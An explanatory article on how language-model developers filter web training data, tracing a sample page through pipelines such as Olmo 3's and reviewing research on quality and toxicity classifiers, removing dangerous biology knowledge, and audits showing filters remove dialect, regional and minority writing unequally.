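# How filtering training data shapes model bias, and how filtering norms differ between countries

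## How training data is filtered, and how filtering changes what remains

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous amount of text. That text is its training data, or corpus, and most of it comes from the public web. Before training starts, developers run filters over the pages they collect and discard most of them. A filter is any rule or small classifying program (a classifier) that removes items from the data.

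Developers filter training data mainly because much of the web is spam, menus and repetition, and training on it wastes computing time. They also filter out abuse, pornography and private data, and in China the law requires them to filter for political content. But a rule aimed at spam can also remove more of one group's writing than another's, and if filtering removes every account of an event, the model has nothing to draw on when a user asks about it.

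*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) describes every selection method as a combination of a function that scores each document and a mechanism that turns the score into a decision, often with a threshold. For example, a complete filter could keep every page whose estimated likelihood of being a Wikipedia article exceeds 0.9. Someone has to choose both what the score measures and where to set the threshold.

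### One page through the pipeline

Suppose a nurse in Lagos publishes a 600-word blog post about a hospital strike. She writes mostly in English, with some sentences in Nigerian Pidgin, and quotes a striker who swears.

Few developers publish enough detail to trace such a page. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides that detail for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, including counts for most steps. The pipeline it describes is also fairly typical. According to *FLUX* (2026), the pipelines that process web archives differ in detail but have largely the same core.

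The post first has to enter a web crawl. The usual source is Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that Albalak and colleagues put at around 250 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion more added each month. Site owners can list in a file named robots.txt what crawlers should leave alone, but they often add these refusals years after a crawler has copied their pages. For *Apertus* (2025), a publicly funded open model, the Swiss developers applied the refusals in force in January 2025 to everything collected since 2013. This removed about 8% of their English tokens (the word fragments in which developers count text) and 4% of the tokens in other languages.

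The next step is rule-based checks. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents. A blocklist of banned words in web addresses, meant to catch spam and pornography, removed about 1% of them. Limits on length removed 40%, limits on symbols 22%, and limits on internal repetition 12.5%. The nurse's post would probably pass all of these. The team took the checks largely from an earlier corpus, DCLM, and the address blocklists from two others, FineWeb and RefinedWeb. When teams reuse rules this way, one team's judgement about what counts as a usable page can end up in many models.

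Some pipelines also apply a blocklist to the text itself. The original version of C4, a widely used English corpus, dropped every page containing any word from a public list of obscenities, however harmless the rest of the page was (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, 2023). A less strict approach uses the list only to select pages for further checking. To remove text useful for making biological weapons, one version of the pipeline in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) sent pages with two or more listed terms to a classifier, which judged the whole text.

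Language identification uses another small classifier, which estimates how likely a page is to be in a given language. Ettinger and colleagues kept pages that scored at least 0.65 for English. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) set the threshold at 0.69 for a Hindi model. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) set it at 0.87 for a Portuguese model but used a different classifier, so the thresholds are not directly comparable. No outside body sets these values. A post that mixes English with Pidgin may well score lower than one in textbook English, and the developer's threshold determines whether it is kept.

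After the rules and the language check, 38.7 billion of the 252.6 billion Olmo documents remained. The order of these checks affects how many pages each one removes but not which pages survive, so developers can run slow checks late. The English filter removed only 2.4% of the pool partly because it ran after most of the other checks, so that figure is a poor guide to how many pages it would have removed alone.

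A toxicity classifier scores how hateful, abusive or obscene a text is, usually after learning from examples that people have labeled. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) lists common English classifiers, some trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and others on Civil Comments, a collection of online reader comments. Their usual threshold for calling a text toxic is 0.5 or 0.6. The *Apertus* developers trained their own classifiers for nine languages. They counted a training example as toxic if it scored above zero in any of five categories, such as religious bias or violence, and then removed the 5% of documents in each language with the highest toxicity scores.

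A quality classifier scores how closely a page resembles text that the developer has chosen as good, so the choice of examples largely determines what counts as "quality". For GPT-3, the examples were Wikipedia, books and a set of selected web pages. Ettinger and colleagues used collections of chatbot conversations and instructions, and a set of plain-language explanations from an online forum. Their bad examples were a sample of ordinary web text. The Polish developers of *PLLuM* (2025) had people annotate documents by hand, then set the thresholds by trial and error. A nurse's first-person account of a strike resembles some of these good examples more than others, so its score depends partly on which ones the developer chose.

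Longpre and colleagues state that neither classifier has a ground truth, so they call a document "toxic" or "quality" if it triggers the relevant classifier. To measure the effects of the two filters, they trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently prepared corpora. Removing low-quality pages improved performance on the tasks they tested but made the models produce more toxic text. Removing toxic pages reduced toxic output but worsened performance on those tasks. This may be partly because the highly toxic documents in the data scored higher for quality than the less toxic ones.

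Developers also remove duplicates. Exact copies made up about two thirds of what Ettinger and colleagues had left. After they also removed near-copies and repeated passages, 9.7 billion documents remained. If three news sites had reprinted the nurse's post, at most one version would normally survive. The team removed duplicates even though pages that many sites copy tend to be better.

In the last step, developers set the mix, which is how much of each source and topic the model will see and how often. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes how the developers of the earlier OLMo 2 kept the top 10% of web pages by quality score. For Olmo 3, they sorted pages into 24 topics, dropped the bottom 40% within each topic, and repeated the best pages up to seven times. They set the proportions by training many tiny models on different blends and choosing the blend they expected to give the best average results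 on a suite of benchmarks. That blend contained far more science, mathematics and software than the web does, which leaves less room for other topics, such as hospital strikes. The people who write the benchmarks therefore indirectly influence what the corpus contains. The final mix has 3.15 billion web documents, about one for every eighty at the start.

### The effect on a group's share

With so much text going, the amount a filter removes says little about fairness. What matters for a group's share of the corpus is its keep rate, the fraction of its documents that survives, compared with the keep rate of everyone else. The relation is exact if one works with odds (the group's documents divided by all the others):

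odds after filtering = odds before filtering × (group's keep rate ÷ keep rate of the rest)

If a group writes 5% of the documents, the odds that a document comes from that group are 5 to 95, or 0.0526. A filter that keeps 30% of the group's documents and 60% of the rest multiplies those odds by 30/60, or 0.5, which lowers them to 0.0263. A share equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the group's share of the remaining documents is about 2.6%. A second filter with the same keep rates halves the odds again.

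| | Group's documents | All other documents | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 500 | 9,500 | 5.0% |
| After one filter | 150 | 5,700 | 2.6% |
| After two filters | 45 | 3,420 | 1.3% |

Keep rates of 3% and 6% would have given the same 2.6%. Even a filter that removes most of the data leaves shares unchanged if it keeps the same fraction of every group, while one that removes little can distort them if its keep rates differ. Small gaps also accumulate. Five filters in a row, each with a keep-rate ratio of 0.9, reduce a group's share from 5% to 3%. The same formula covers repeated data in the training mix, with the average number of copies in place of the keep rate.

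Multiplying the keep rates of two filters gives the overall share kept only if the second rate is measured on the documents that passed the first filter. Two filters that reject the same pages remove fewer pages in total than two that reject different ones, and running an identical filter twice removes nothing more. Filters are often applied in series. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish model whose developers applied their own quality filter to the Turkish part of FineWeb2, which had already been filtered by its makers.

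Some measured ratios between groups' keep rates are close to one. *CORTEX* (2026) reports that a common language identifier recognises 98.4% of Chinese test passages and 100% of English ones. In a corpus of both languages, that gap alone would reduce a 5% Chinese share to 4.9%. Developers can also set the ratio deliberately. *Apertus* kept the best third of documents in each of 20 large languages and a random third in every other language, so no language's share changed. Its successor, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), kept the top 10% in each of 100 languages and a random 10% in the rest. This equalises keep rates only between languages. Within Portuguese, for example, keep rates can still differ by region or social class.

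### Missing facts and withheld facts

Filtering mostly shapes pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Pretraining took over 90% of the computing power spent on Olmo 3's base model, which is the model before developers teach it how to behave. In post-training, developers show the model example answers, train it to prefer some answers over others, and reward it for correct solutions. They also teach it what to refuse and what tone to take. The norms at this stage are usually internal company policy, though the Swiss team publishes a charter of principles that guides its post-training. A company that runs a model as an online service can also add a guardrail, a separate model that checks questions and answers while the system is in use.

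A user who asks about the Lagos strike and gets no useful answer cannot easily tell which of these stages is responsible. If filters removed every account of the strike, the model never learned of it. If post-training taught the model to avoid the subject, it still has the information, and a reworded question may bring it out. If a guardrail blocked the reply, the model may have produced a correct answer that the user never saw.

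Filtering a subject out of training data can leave a lasting gap in a model's knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from a corpus and trained models on the rest. The models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out biology relevant to weapons, then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on such text. The gap persisted through up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens, whereas several hundred steps or fewer are usually enough to undo safeguards that developers add in post-training. The filtered models could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it, such as through a search tool.

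The gap may be less lasting than those figures suggest. In *DETER* (2026), a model trained without medical text caught up with its unfiltered counterpart at predicting medical articles after training on only about 100,000 tokens of them. The two tests differ, since a model can get better at predicting medical prose by picking up its vocabulary and style, well before it can answer hard questions. But a developer may still undo part of a filter's effect by later adding even a little of the missing text.

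Filtering can also make facts rarer without removing them entirely. If a filter removes nine of ten pages about the strike, the one left may not be enough for a model to answer questions about it. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models do poorly on questions when their training data contains only a few related documents. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that performance falls non-linearly as a fact gets rarer. Models often make up answers about such rare facts. So if a group's subjects were rare to begin with, a drop in its share from 5% to 2.6% may remove more than half of what a model could have told people about it.

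### Three meanings of "bias"

People who argue about filtering use the word "bias" for at least three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

Unequal removal means that a filter keeps a smaller share of one group's documents than of other groups' documents. It is a property of the filter and the corpus, so researchers can measure it before training a model, as audits of particular filters do. Political leaning is a consistent tendency of a text or a model to favour one side on policy questions. A model's leaning appears in its answers, so post-training can change it after the corpus is fixed. Suppressed facts are true statements that a model fails to give because filters removed some or all of their sources, post-training taught the model to avoid them, or a guardrail blocks them from its output.

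The keep-rate formula applies to political groups as well as dialects. A filter that halves the odds that a remaining page comes from one party may well shift a model's political leaning, but it may not if the removed pages differ from the rest more in style than in opinion. Suppression can be even harder to see in the totals. Deleting all 500 pages about a single strike from a corpus of ten billion pages would not visibly change any group's share.

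## The view that filtering is quality control and harm reduction

Most developers see filtering as ordinary quality control. A company can afford to train a model on only so many tokens, and every token of advertising, menu text or gibberish takes the place of one that might have taught the model something. A cleaner corpus should therefore give a better model for the same money. There is a similar argument for safety. A model trained on a great deal of abuse will reproduce some of it, and one trained on instructions for making a virus more infectious may pass them on. It seems better to leave such text out than to include it and later train the model not to reproduce it.

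The evidence that filtering saves computing is fairly strong. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, built an English web corpus of 15 trillion tokens. The team trained more than 70 small models that differed only in their data, and chose filters largely by how well the models did on standard tests. They also made FineWeb-Edu, a much smaller corpus of educational pages. A model trained on it reached 33.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, after 38 billion tokens. A model trained on the next best open corpus needed 300 billion tokens, about eight times as many, to do about as well. That is a large saving, though both scores are low, since guessing alone gives 25%.

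Developers run such experiments because intuitions about junk are often wrong. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 of their web snapshots, the tenth of a 2013 snapshot that survived was worse than the nine tenths they had removed. It contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately gave better results. They also tested a rule from the older C4 corpus that drops every line without a final punctuation mark. It improved test scores but removed about 30% of the tokens, so they replaced it with three narrower rules that together removed about 22% and gave better scores. Some junk still remained. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) scored individual lines in a sample of FineWeb for quality, and 8% fell below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

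### How developers build a quality classifier

Simple rules can catch gibberish, but they cannot tell a clear explanation from a poor one. A large language model can do so reasonably well, but running one on billions of pages costs too much. The usual solution is to have a large model grade a sample of pages and train a small model to imitate the grades. Penedo and colleagues built the FineWeb-Edu classifier in four steps:

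1. They had Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, grade 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Their prompt awarded points one at a time as a page met further criteria. It also told the model to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, because otherwise it might have favored highly technical pages.
2. They trained a small model on 410,000 of the grades. It converts a page into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then combines those numbers into a predicted grade.
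3. They compared its predictions with the other 50,000 grades. For the question of whether a page deserved at least a 3, it achieved an F1 score of 82%. (F1 is a combined measure of how many good pages a classifier finds and how many of its picks are right.)
4. They ran the small model over all of FineWeb, which took 6,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, and kept the pages with a predicted grade of 3 or more.

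The amount of text kept depends heavily on the threshold. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a threshold of 3 on the grading scale leaves 1.3 trillion tokens, while a threshold of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion. These are about 9% and 36% of FineWeb, respectively. Penedo and colleagues chose 3 because it gave the best balance between tests of knowledge and other tests, such as choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

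In a comparison at 350 billion tokens, training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Education and history took up a larger share of FineWeb-Edu than of FineWeb, and business, entertainment and travel took up a smaller share. The Lagos nurse's post about a hospital strike would probably get a low grade under FineWeb-Edu's filter, however well she wrote it, because it does not teach a school subject.

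*TBDFILTERING*, a 2026 paper from Google by Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, describes a newer method that does without the small model. The method groups similar texts into clusters, and those into larger clusters, to form a tree. Starting at the top, a program samples up to 100 texts from a cluster and has a large model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grade them. The program accepts the whole cluster if the average grade is high enough and rejects it if the average is low enough. Otherwise, it splits the cluster into its parts and repeats the process on each. With grades rescaled from 0 to 1, one version used 0.6 as the cut-off for accepting and 0.2 for rejecting. The large model had to read fewer than 10% of the texts.

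The authors prove a limit on how much good text the basic version of the method can lose. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average grade of everything it rejects is at most

α + √( ln(1.3K/δ) / N )

where α is the cut-off for rejecting, K is the number of clusters in the final division and N is the number of texts sampled from each. For 1,000 clusters, 100 samples and a 5% chance of error, the square root comes to 0.32. With a cut-off of 0.2, the proof therefore guarantees only that the rejected text would average no more than 0.52. Actual errors are probably much smaller, since the formula covers the worst case. But even a tight guarantee would only concern agreement with the large model's grades. It could not show that the grades themselves were sensible.

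To test the method, Busa-Fekete and colleagues trained models with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each on 172 billion tokens. Compared with random samples of the same corpora, the filtered text improved average results on eight tests by 1 to 5% in relative terms, so a score of 50 would rise to between 50.5 and 52.5. The gain is modest, but the corpora had already been through basic filtering. The method also beat the FineWeb-Edu classifier at the two smaller sizes and matched it at the largest. The researchers call this comparison inconclusive because the two methods relied on grades from different large models.

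### Testing quality and toxicity filters separately

FineWeb's developers were looking for the best way to filter data. In their 2023 experiments with 28 models, Longpre and colleagues applied quality and toxicity filters separately and at several thresholds, so their results are more useful for seeing what each kind of filter does.

The quality classifier came from PaLM, a 2022 Google model, and favored pages resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing the worst 9% of C4 improved average performance on question answering by 2.5% compared with training on all of it. With 54% of the corpus removed, the model was still 0.7% ahead. Removing the 27% of text that the classifier rated best lowered performance by 3.1%. These results are good evidence that the classifier was measuring something useful.

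But the benefits were uneven. At the mildest threshold, results on academic and biomedical questions rose by more than 6%, while results on questions about books fell by 2.2%. At the strictest threshold, the drop on books reached 6.7%, even though the classifier's examples of good text included books. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a single measure of quality is not enough.

For toxicity they used Perspective, a Google classifier that scores text from 0 to 1. The table gives their results on C4 as percentage changes compared with a model trained on the whole corpus. "Toxic output" combines several tests of how readily a model produces toxic text. "Recognizing toxicity" is how well a model identifies toxic text after further training on that task.

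| Pages removed | Share of C4 kept | Toxic output | Recognizing toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Least toxic pages (below 0.06) | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

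The strictest filter cut toxic output by about half, as its supporters would hope, but it also made the model worse at recognizing toxicity. This is a real drawback because online platforms use language models to moderate comments. In the reverse experiment, shown in the last row, removing the least toxic pages produced the best recognition of all but also increased toxic output.

The old blocklist of obscenities did worse than the classifier. The blocklist removed 21% of C4 and reduced toxic output by 26%, while the classifier removed 24% and reduced it by 35%.

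Longpre and colleagues trained only one model for most settings, so differences of a point or so may be noise. A stricter filter also leaves less text to train on, which could explain part of the drop in question-answering performance. Still, as the filter became stricter, models produced less toxic output and became worse at recognizing toxicity. Both trends were fairly steady, and both also appeared on a second corpus, the Pile. They suggest that developers filter toxic text sparingly, so that models learn to recognize toxicity during pretraining, and rely on later methods to curb toxic output.

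### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

The case for filtering is stronger when filtering aims to remove a specific body of facts. It is strongest for open-weight models because anyone can download and retrain them, so their developers cannot rely on guardrails to block answers.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered out biology relevant to weapons and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They built their blocklist by having a large model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The stricter version of their filter removed every document with two or more of these terms, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, and the version with a classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

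Measuring what a model does not know was difficult because always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the standard test of this knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues therefore excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

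On the ordinary multiple-choice version, a post-training method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, suppressed biothreat knowledge somewhat better than filtering did. But its effect quickly wore off when the team trained the models further on unrelated Wikipedia text. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores. The best argument for filtering over later safeguards is probably that a model has no hidden knowledge to recover if it never learned the material.

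The filter also removed a lot of harmless text. In the last stage of pretraining, the blocklist alone removed 9.4% of documents, while the blocklist followed by a classifier removed 5.0%. The classifier would therefore have kept nearly half of the documents that the blocklist alone removed. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and they acknowledge that this may affect models in ways that standard tests do not detect. Their models withstood retraining on 300 million tokens, which they concede is not much computing for a determined attacker. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power. The documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce.

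Rathi and Radford tried to reduce this waste by filtering tokens instead of whole documents. An article about farming may contain one sentence on infectious disease, and a document filter has to either keep that sentence or remove the whole article. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained a classifier with 224 million parameters to label each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides of it, because "virus" can refer to a pathogen or to malicious software. In the stronger version of their method, they replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict them.

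They trained models ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and calculated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. At the largest size, it would need about one seven-thousandth of the computing used to train the token-filtered model, or about one thirtieth of that used to train the document-filtered model. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

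That trend is encouraging, but 1.8 billion parameters is small. The authors warn that it could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a lot from the few passages the filter misses. The method also depends heavily on accurate labels. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and deliberately adding even a few more errors made the filter much less effective. Setting a lower threshold for removal can compensate, but it also removes more harmless text.

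### The argument that toxic text can help

The main technical objection to filtering out toxic text comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They argue that developers should judge a corpus by how the model turns out after post-training, and that a model trained on some toxic text is easier to correct.

Their explanation concerns how models store concepts. Researchers often treat a concept as a direction in the space of a model's internal activity. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of concept *i* as

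E*ᵢ* = max |v*ᵢ* · v*ⱼ*|, taken over all other concepts *j*

where each v is a direction of length one. A value of 0 means that the concept is independent of all the others, and a value of 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. In a toy model with only four dimensions, a rare concept became less entangled as the authors added more training data about it. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model that has seen little of it will store it mixed up with other things, and developers will find it hard to suppress the toxicity without damaging something else.

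To test this, they trained models with 1 billion parameters on a constant amount of text from C4 and added between 0 and 25% of posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. They then "steered" the models by shifting their internal activity away from the toxic direction as they wrote. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, one set of prompts gave these results:

| | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
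| No steering | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general language ability more than the clean model's, so the bottom row overstates its advantage. In a fairer comparison, the 4chan model with weak steering was still less toxic than the clean model with strong steering (16.3 against 19.8), and better at predicting ordinary text. More conventional post-training showed the same pattern. Training on people's or models' preferences between answers left the 4chan model at 27.5 and the clean one at 38.9, though after training on example answers the two differed by less than two points. Adding more than 10% of 4chan text made steering less effective again.

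These are small models, and the toxic text came from one forum. The 4chan models also trained on more text in total, which may have helped them a little. Before correction, they were more toxic than the clean model, which matters if a developer releases the base model or users can switch the steering off. Even so, the result fits what Longpre and colleagues found about recognition.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that the argument holds for tendencies but not for knowledge. They suggest that a model needs no precise information to be insulting and can learn the habit from text that no filter would remove, whereas knowing how to alter a virus depends on facts found in a small number of documents. They present this as speculation, but they have some evidence for the claim about tendencies. They tested another group's models, which had been trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found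 that they were not consistently harder to retrain for harmful behavior than unfiltered models.

Rathi and Radford provide evidence for the harm reduction half of this view. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model with medical tokens removed from its training data refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The model with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a token-filtered model can recognize medical questions without knowing medicine because it only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This does not work for toxicity, because insults usually consist of familiar words. The filtered models also struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, so a developer probably could not teach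 one to refuse only one branch of medicine.

On this evidence, filtering works well for keeping specific dangerous facts out of a model but seems to work poorly for making it polite. Developers may do better to leave some toxic text in the training data and reduce toxic behavior in post-training.

### Success measured in English exam questions

Whether filtering gives a "better" model depends on what developers measure, and they mostly measure performance on academic tests in English. Penedo and colleagues and Busa-Fekete and colleagues relied on essentially the same eight tests. Penedo and colleagues chose theirs partly because these tests give stable results even with small models. They acknowledge that an evaluation closer to how people use language models might be more reliable.

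The evidence is also partly circular, because the FineWeb-Edu classifier selects pages that would be useful in school, and its largest gain was on school science questions. When Busa-Fekete and colleagues applied the same classifier to three corpora, the ARC score rose 11% in relative terms. None of the other seven scores changed by much more than 1%, and five fell slightly. A filter that selects for one kind of writing can therefore look like a general improvement if the tests favor that kind of writing.

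Some losses do not show up in these tests. Penedo and colleagues also checked how well their models predicted text from different sources. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better on Wikipedia and academic papers, but worse on Reddit and on tweets in African American English. This is a first sign that quality filters may treat social groups unequally.

There is even less evidence for other languages. Longpre and colleagues worked with two English corpora and note that the make-up of the data matters even more for models in other languages, where good text is harder to find. They also think that deciding what to remove requires value judgements, and that every such filter involves developers "intentionally modifying the bias of their datasets and thus their models".

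## The view that filters decide whose language counts

Critics of filtering start from the value judgements that Longpre and colleagues mention, especially the choice of examples for a quality classifier. If the examples of good writing come mostly from one part of society, text written in a similar way will get higher scores, and the language model will learn that group's language better than other people's. Critics therefore argue that no filter is neutral, even one built only to remove junk.

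Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, call such choices a "language ideology", sociolinguists' term for the mostly unspoken beliefs that make one way of writing seem more correct than another. Gururangan and colleagues think nobody can build a corpus without adopting one. GPT-3's examples of good text were Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Queen Victoria is the only woman among the ten people English Wikipedia mentions most often. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29. In an open copy of the Reddit-based collection, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the two largest sources were the BBC and *The Guardian*.

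### The GPT-3 filter and school newspapers

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from OpenAI's description to see whose writing it would favor. The filter is a simple classifier that uses the words on a page to estimate the probability that the page came from the good collections rather than a random sample of the web. The rebuilt version classified about 92% of test pages correctly.

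They then needed text from writers of known backgrounds, which is hard to find on the web, so they used 910,000 articles that 1,410 American high school newspapers published between 2010 and 2019. Each school has a ZIP code, so the team could match its average score with census data on the area.

Schools in urban, educated and wealthy areas scored higher, as did larger schools. With the other factors held constant, a rise of one percentage point in the average score went with any one of the following:

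- a county with 14 percentage points more of its people in urban areas
- 17 percentage points more adults with college degrees
- a doubling of home values
- four times as many students

Each effect is modest, but they add up. Suppose one school is in a fully urban county and another is in a fully rural one. The urban school has four times as many students, local homes are worth four times as much, and 60% of local adults have degrees, compared with 20% near the rural school. The estimated gap between the two schools is then about 12 points. Still, all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

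Topic and style mattered more. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than articles about food, and articles about sports 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. The Lagos nurse's post would probably have scored poorly because it was short and written in the first person.

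The researchers also compared the filter with other standards of good writing. Articles from factually unreliable news sites scored about as well as articles from reliable ones. The filter's scores for 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades, and depended far more on which question the student had answered. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays tended to score below fan fiction.

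These comparisons seem to count against the filter more than the demographic results do. School newspapers are an unusual kind of text, and all of these used the same website template, so the sample is not representative even of American schools. But if a score is a poor guide to accuracy or skill, "quality" is a misleading name for it, because it mostly measures resemblance to the examples.

### The C4 blocklist

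A blocklist needs no examples, but someone still has to choose the words. The list used to filter the C4 corpus was originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting obscenities as people typed. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) sorted 100,000 of the pages it removed into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

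Mentions of sexual orientation were more likely to trigger removal than mentions of race or ethnicity. The team read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Some of them discussed same-sex marriage. Removing such pages is a real loss, but most of the sampled pages were the kind of text the list was meant to catch.

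The best-known result concerns dialect. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model, trained on 60 million tweets and US census data, to estimate which variety of English each page resembled. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) give page counts in *Data Caricatures* that allow a rough check. The same dialect model labeled 447,032 pages as African American English before the blocklist and 280,604 after it, a drop of 37%, while the whole corpus shrank by about 8%. They also found that grammatical features of the dialect, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", became rarer in the pages the model had labeled.

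But the labels are unreliable. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers to check 1,054 texts that the model had labeled as African American English. They found features of the dialect in only 45% of the texts labeled with 50 to 60% confidence, and in 23% of those labeled with at least 90% confidence. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names. One song lyric that the paper gives as an example reads like Nigerian Pidgin. So the 42% figure probably describes a mixture of dialect writing, lyrics and spam, and the rate for people writing in their own dialect could be higher or lower.

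Newer filters seem to have the same tendency. Deas and colleagues tested 16 of them on web pages, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than White-aligned English. Two of the three exceptions were trained with Wikipedia as an example of good text, which is some evidence against the argument that Wikipedia's narrow authorship keeps other people's language out.

### Websites by occupation and region

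School newspapers and tweets cover only a small part of the web. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied much more of it by using what website owners write about themselves. They collected "about" pages from 10.3 million websites, extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations, and paired each "about" page with a random page from the same site. They then ran ten filters on those pages, six that measured quality and four that identified English.

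Developers set different thresholds, so for most of the filters the team considered two cases, one in which a developer keeps only the top 10% of pages and one in which a developer removes only the bottom 10%. If a filter were unrelated to occupation, about 10% of each occupation's pages would be kept in the first case and removed in the second. The actual figures varied widely:

| Examples of good text | Kept in the top 10% | Removed in the bottom 10% |
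|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages (as for GPT-3) | Game developers 37% | Home inspectors 33% |
| Reddit-linked pages only | Game developers 43% | Real estate agents 25% |
| Wikipedia only | Sopranos 33% | Dental assistants 20% |

Each classifier largely favored the subjects common in its examples. Wikipedia has many articles about music, and Reddit users share many links about software. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also got lower quality scores, though the relationship was weak.

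All the filters tended to keep a larger share of individuals' pages than of organizations' pages, although Lucy and colleagues had predicted the opposite because organizations can pay for editing. A set of simple rules, for example, removed 28.3% of organizations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. The researchers also found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its economic output, although they had expected one.

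The language filters treated regions differently. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. This is partly because Eastern Asian sites in the sample often listed products, which scored badly everywhere. But Asian pages still had the lowest scores on all four language filters after the team controlled for topic and length. Some of these pages contained names that the filters mistook for another language, and others actually mixed languages. The study had already left out pages that scored below 0.5 for English, so it may understate how much of this writing developers filter out.

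Filters are only one source of regional imbalance. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) reports that the FineWeb corpora contain text about every combination of region and cultural topic it checked, but the amounts differ between regions by a factor of more than 100. The paper does not separate the effect of filtering from differences in what people put on the web. Removing text is also not always harmful, because some writers, as Lucy and colleagues point out, would prefer that nobody train a model on their work.

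### Images, and reweighting as a remedy

Image generators learn from captioned pictures, which developers often filter with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption matches a picture. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited this method on 12.8 million picture-caption pairs from DataComp, a public benchmark. They kept the highest-scoring 30%, as DataComp's creators had done.

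The dataset has no information about the people in it, so the researchers inferred it from captions, web addresses and face-analysis software. In about 11,000 pictures with a single face, the software counted 42.1% more male than female faces before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so the female share fell from about 41% to 38%. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words. Pictures from many non-Western websites also passed less often.

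Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification", because groups that were already scarce became scarcer. The pattern did not hold in every case. Among people who looked younger than 20, female faces passed more often than male ones. Among racial groups, faces classified as Black had the highest pass rate and those classified as Asian the lowest. The researchers acknowledge that some groups may appear more often on websites with careful captions, in which case the filter would be responding to the captions rather than the people.

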